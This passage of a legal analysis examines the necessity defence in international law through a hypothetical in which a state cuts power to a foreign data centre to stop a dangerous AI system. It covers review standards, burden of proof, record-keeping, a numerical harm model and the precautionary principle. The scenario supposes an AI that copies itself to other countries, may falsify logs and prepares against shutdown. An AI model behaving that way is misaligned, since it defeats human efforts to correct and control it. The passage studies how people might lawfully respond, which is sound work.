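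A margin of appreciation has the least support, and it is hard to reconcile with *Oil Platforms*, where the Court refused any such discretion. According to Manton, no tribunal has clearly granted such a margin for the "only way" condition, except possibly the one in *LG&E*, which Manton thinks applied the condition far too leniently. The coastal state's judgment is also not final under the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, because Article VIII allows a party that disputes a measure to demand conciliation and, if that fails, arbitration.

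The European Court of Human Rights' approach suggests a compromise. The Court gives governments wide latitude when they claim that an emergency threatens the life of the nation. According to Manton, it had never rejected such a claim as of 2016. It then examines much more closely whether the situation strictly required the measures they took. Applied to A, this approach would give some deference to its view that an attack was coming and much less to its view that only a power cut would work.

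The best of the committee's three standards is probably that of a reasonable, qualified decision-maker at the time. The word "qualified" matters because a minister who knows nothing about cloud computing might honestly believe that the only way to stop a program is to cut power to the building. A tribunal should ask what someone who had consulted competent engineers would have concluded.

Under this standard, the tribunal can still use later evidence to establish what information was available to A when it acted. For example, the provider's records might show that it sent A a complete list of the workloads at 1 pm, before A acted, and that A's officials never opened the message. The list would still count as information available to A.

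### Singh's three steps and the burden of proof

Singh turns the same idea into a procedure for tribunals:

1. The tribunal examines what the state did at the time to identify alternatives.
2. It considers whether those efforts were reasonable, given how grave and how close the danger was.
3. It can then require the other side to name a particular alternative that the state should have known about and considered.

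Singh calls the last step novel, because the state that pleads necessity normally has to prove that its measure was the only way. Taken to the extreme, that burden would require A to rule out every measure anyone could imagine. Under Singh's test, A would first have to show that it made a serious effort. If A showed this, B would have to say what A overlooked.

Suppose that, within four hours, A asked the provider and B's government for help, consulted two cloud engineers and considered a filter at its own border. That would probably satisfy the first two steps. B might then point to the single access key. A would answer that it neither knew nor should have known about the key, and the plea would survive. If B could show that the key appeared in a warning the provider had published the previous week, A would struggle to sustain the plea.

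How much effort is required depends on the time available. Four hours of inquiries would look inadequate if A had known about the system for a month, but more than adequate if it had only half a day. Singh admits that "reasonable" is an imprecise standard that leaves considerable uncertainty.

The test works well for alternatives that A missed but is less helpful for one that A considered and rejected. If B names workload suspension, A will reply that it knew about suspension and thought it had only a 50 percent chance of working. The three steps do not settle whether that is a good enough reason, so a tribunal would still need to answer the committee's question about relative effectiveness.

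It would also need to know what A has to prove. Manton proposes the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely than not. If this standard were applied to the claim that suspension would have failed, A would lose where suspension had a 60 percent chance of success and win where it had a 40 percent chance. A small change in an engineer's estimate would then decide the case.

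A tribunal could also apply the standard to the claim that suspension would have left A in grave danger. If suspension had a 60 percent chance of success, A would have faced a 40 percent chance of losing its emergency services, which most people would call grave. A could prove that this risk more probably than not existed, even though suspension would probably have worked. This approach better fits a threshold based on the remaining danger. It also helps A considerably, so a tribunal that adopted it would need to examine closely the basis for the 60 percent estimate.

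### The record that A should keep

All of this makes the written record important. Singh expects a standard based on reasonable steps to shift attention towards the evidence that states compile, and Crawford's risk assessment would serve the same purpose. A should write down its reasons before it cuts the power, even if it has time for only a page, because a memorandum written months later would look like an excuse.

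For each measure it considered, including the power cut, A should record how likely its engineers thought it was to work, how long it would take, what harm it might do, and whether the system would detect it. The estimates can be rough or given as ranges. A should also record the names and qualifications of the people who made them, and any disagreement. A record in which every expert agreed that only a power cut would work may be less convincing than one in which an engineer objected and someone answered the objection.

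The file should assess the power cut as critically as the suspension. If it details how the provider might miss a workload but omits the building's backup generators, a tribunal may suspect that A had already decided on the power cut.

The file should also contain A's messages to B and the provider, with the times of the replies. Article III of the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* requires a coastal state both to consult and to use its best endeavours to avoid risking human life, which suggests that A should also record whatever it did to protect the hospital group's patients.

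Some copies should be on paper or on a machine with no network connection. Otherwise, a system that can falsify logs could alter the evidence, and one that could read the file would learn about the power cut in advance.

### An illustration with numbers

The calculation below illustrates how the order in which A acts can matter as much as the chance that each measure works. Its figures are invented, it is not a legal test, and no court has used anything like it.

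Suppose the system will do 1,000 units of harm if it continues (*L* = 1,000). Suspending the workloads has a 60 percent chance of stopping it (*s* = 0.6), and cutting the power has an 80 percent chance (*b* = 0.8). The suspension does 1 unit of harm to bystanders, and the power cut does 100. If A could use only one of them, the expected harm would be 401 units with the suspension and 300 with the power cut, so the power cut would be better.

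But A can try the suspension first and cut the power if it fails. The risk is that a failed suspension alerts the system, which then copies itself elsewhere or prepares for the power cut. Let *d* be the share of the power cut's chance of success that A loses in this way. If *d* is 0.5, a failed suspension reduces that chance from 80 to 40 percent. The average costs are:

- Power cut at once: (1 − *b*)*L* + 100
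- Suspension first: 1 + (1 − *s*)[100 + (1 − *b*(1 − *d*))*L*]

In the second line, A always causes the 1 unit of harm from the suspension. If the suspension fails, A also causes the 100 units from the power cut, which may itself fail.

| Chance that suspension works (*s*) | Share of the power cut's chance lost (*d*) | Suspension first | Power cut at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 121 | 300 |
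| 0.6 | 0.5 | 281 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 361 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 241 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 561 | 300 |

It is better to try the suspension first until *d* reaches about 0.56 if the chance of success is 60 percent, but only until about 0.09 if the chance is 20 percent. A weak selective measure is therefore worth trying if it gives the system no warning, but not if it gives a lot. With no warning, even a 1 percent chance of success would just about justify the attempt.

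A simple threshold for the chance of success does not fit these results. A measure with a 20 percent chance of working would hardly count as a real alternative, because A could not safely rely on it alone, yet A should try it first if the attempt is quick and silent. At *d* = 0.75, A does better to cut the power at once, even though suspension would probably have worked. A lawyer therefore needs to ask the engineers how quick and silent an attempt at suspension would be, as well as whether it is likely to succeed.

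In the second row, A has a 76 percent chance of stopping the system if it tries the suspension first, compared with 80 percent if it cuts the power immediately. Trying the suspension first lowers the chance of success by four percentage points, but it creates a 60 percent chance that nobody has to cut off the 4,000 customers. Arimatsu and Schmitt's rule would probably require A to try the suspension first, because the overall chances of success are roughly equal.

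The answer changes if A ignores the 100 units of harm that the power cut does in B. The counted harm is then 200 units if A cuts the power at once and 241 if it tries the suspension first, so A would choose the power cut. Article V(3) of the Convention does not permit a state to ignore such harm when it responds to an oil spill, since the damage that the measures may cause is one of the article's three factors.

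Delay can also reverse the result. In the second row, trying the suspension first is better by only 19 units, so if the attack does 50 units of damage while the engineers attempt it, cutting the power immediately becomes the better choice.

The weakness is that A can get whatever result it likes by raising *d*. Nobody has measured how often a real migrating AI system reacts to a failed suspension, so A would need evidence about this particular system. A could check whether the system responded when someone cancelled one of its keys, whether its workloads monitor one another, and whether the provider can pause all 40 at once.

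A failed suspension may also reveal that the power cut is no longer worthwhile. If the engineers find copies in other countries, the chance that a power cut in B will stop the system may fall sharply, even if the suspension gave no warning. Once that chance is below 10 percent, the power cut in this example does more harm than it can be expected to prevent, so A should leave the power on.

### Whether precaution favours the power cut

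A may object that this calculation misses the point, because one should not take chances with a dangerous AI system. The legal version of this objection is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. In its classic form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Manton quotes, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

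An escaped copy of the system may be impossible to recall, so the reference to irreversible damage suits A. But the principle is about the environment, the Declaration is not binding, and lawyers disagree about whether the principle is a legal rule at all. Manton sees it more modestly, as an influence on how tribunals apply other rules. Under Article 25, it could lower the likelihood of danger that a state has to show when the science is uncertain. Crawford considered writing the principle into the article but decided against it, partly to keep the plea narrow.

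Even in that role, the principle mainly helps A to prove the danger. It does not determine which measure A should take, and the phrase "cost-effective" suggests that the cost of the measure still counts. The harm from a power cut is also much more certain than the harm it is supposed to prevent, because all 4,000 customers will lose service, while the attack on A's emergency services may never come.

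B can also make a precautionary argument. Nobody knows exactly what will happen to the hospital group's patients when the computers go down, or whether the databases will recover, and death is irreversible too. If uncertainty about serious harm justifies caution, it also justifies caution about the power cut.

A has a better argument if the possible loss is much greater than any harm the power cut could do. If *L* is 10,000 instead of 1,000, with *s* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.5, the expected loss is 2,100 with an immediate power cut and 2,441 if the suspension is tried first. This reverses the result for the smaller *L*, because the power cut's advantage of four percentage points in safety now outweighs the chance of sparing the customers.

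But higher stakes do not always favour the power cut. In this example, trying the suspension first gives A the better overall chance of stopping the system whenever *d* is below 0.375, however large *L* becomes, because two attempts are then more likely to succeed than one. Even a government that cared only about stopping the system would begin with the suspension if it expected this to give the system little warning. To skip the suspension, A would need a reason to think that this system would notice it.
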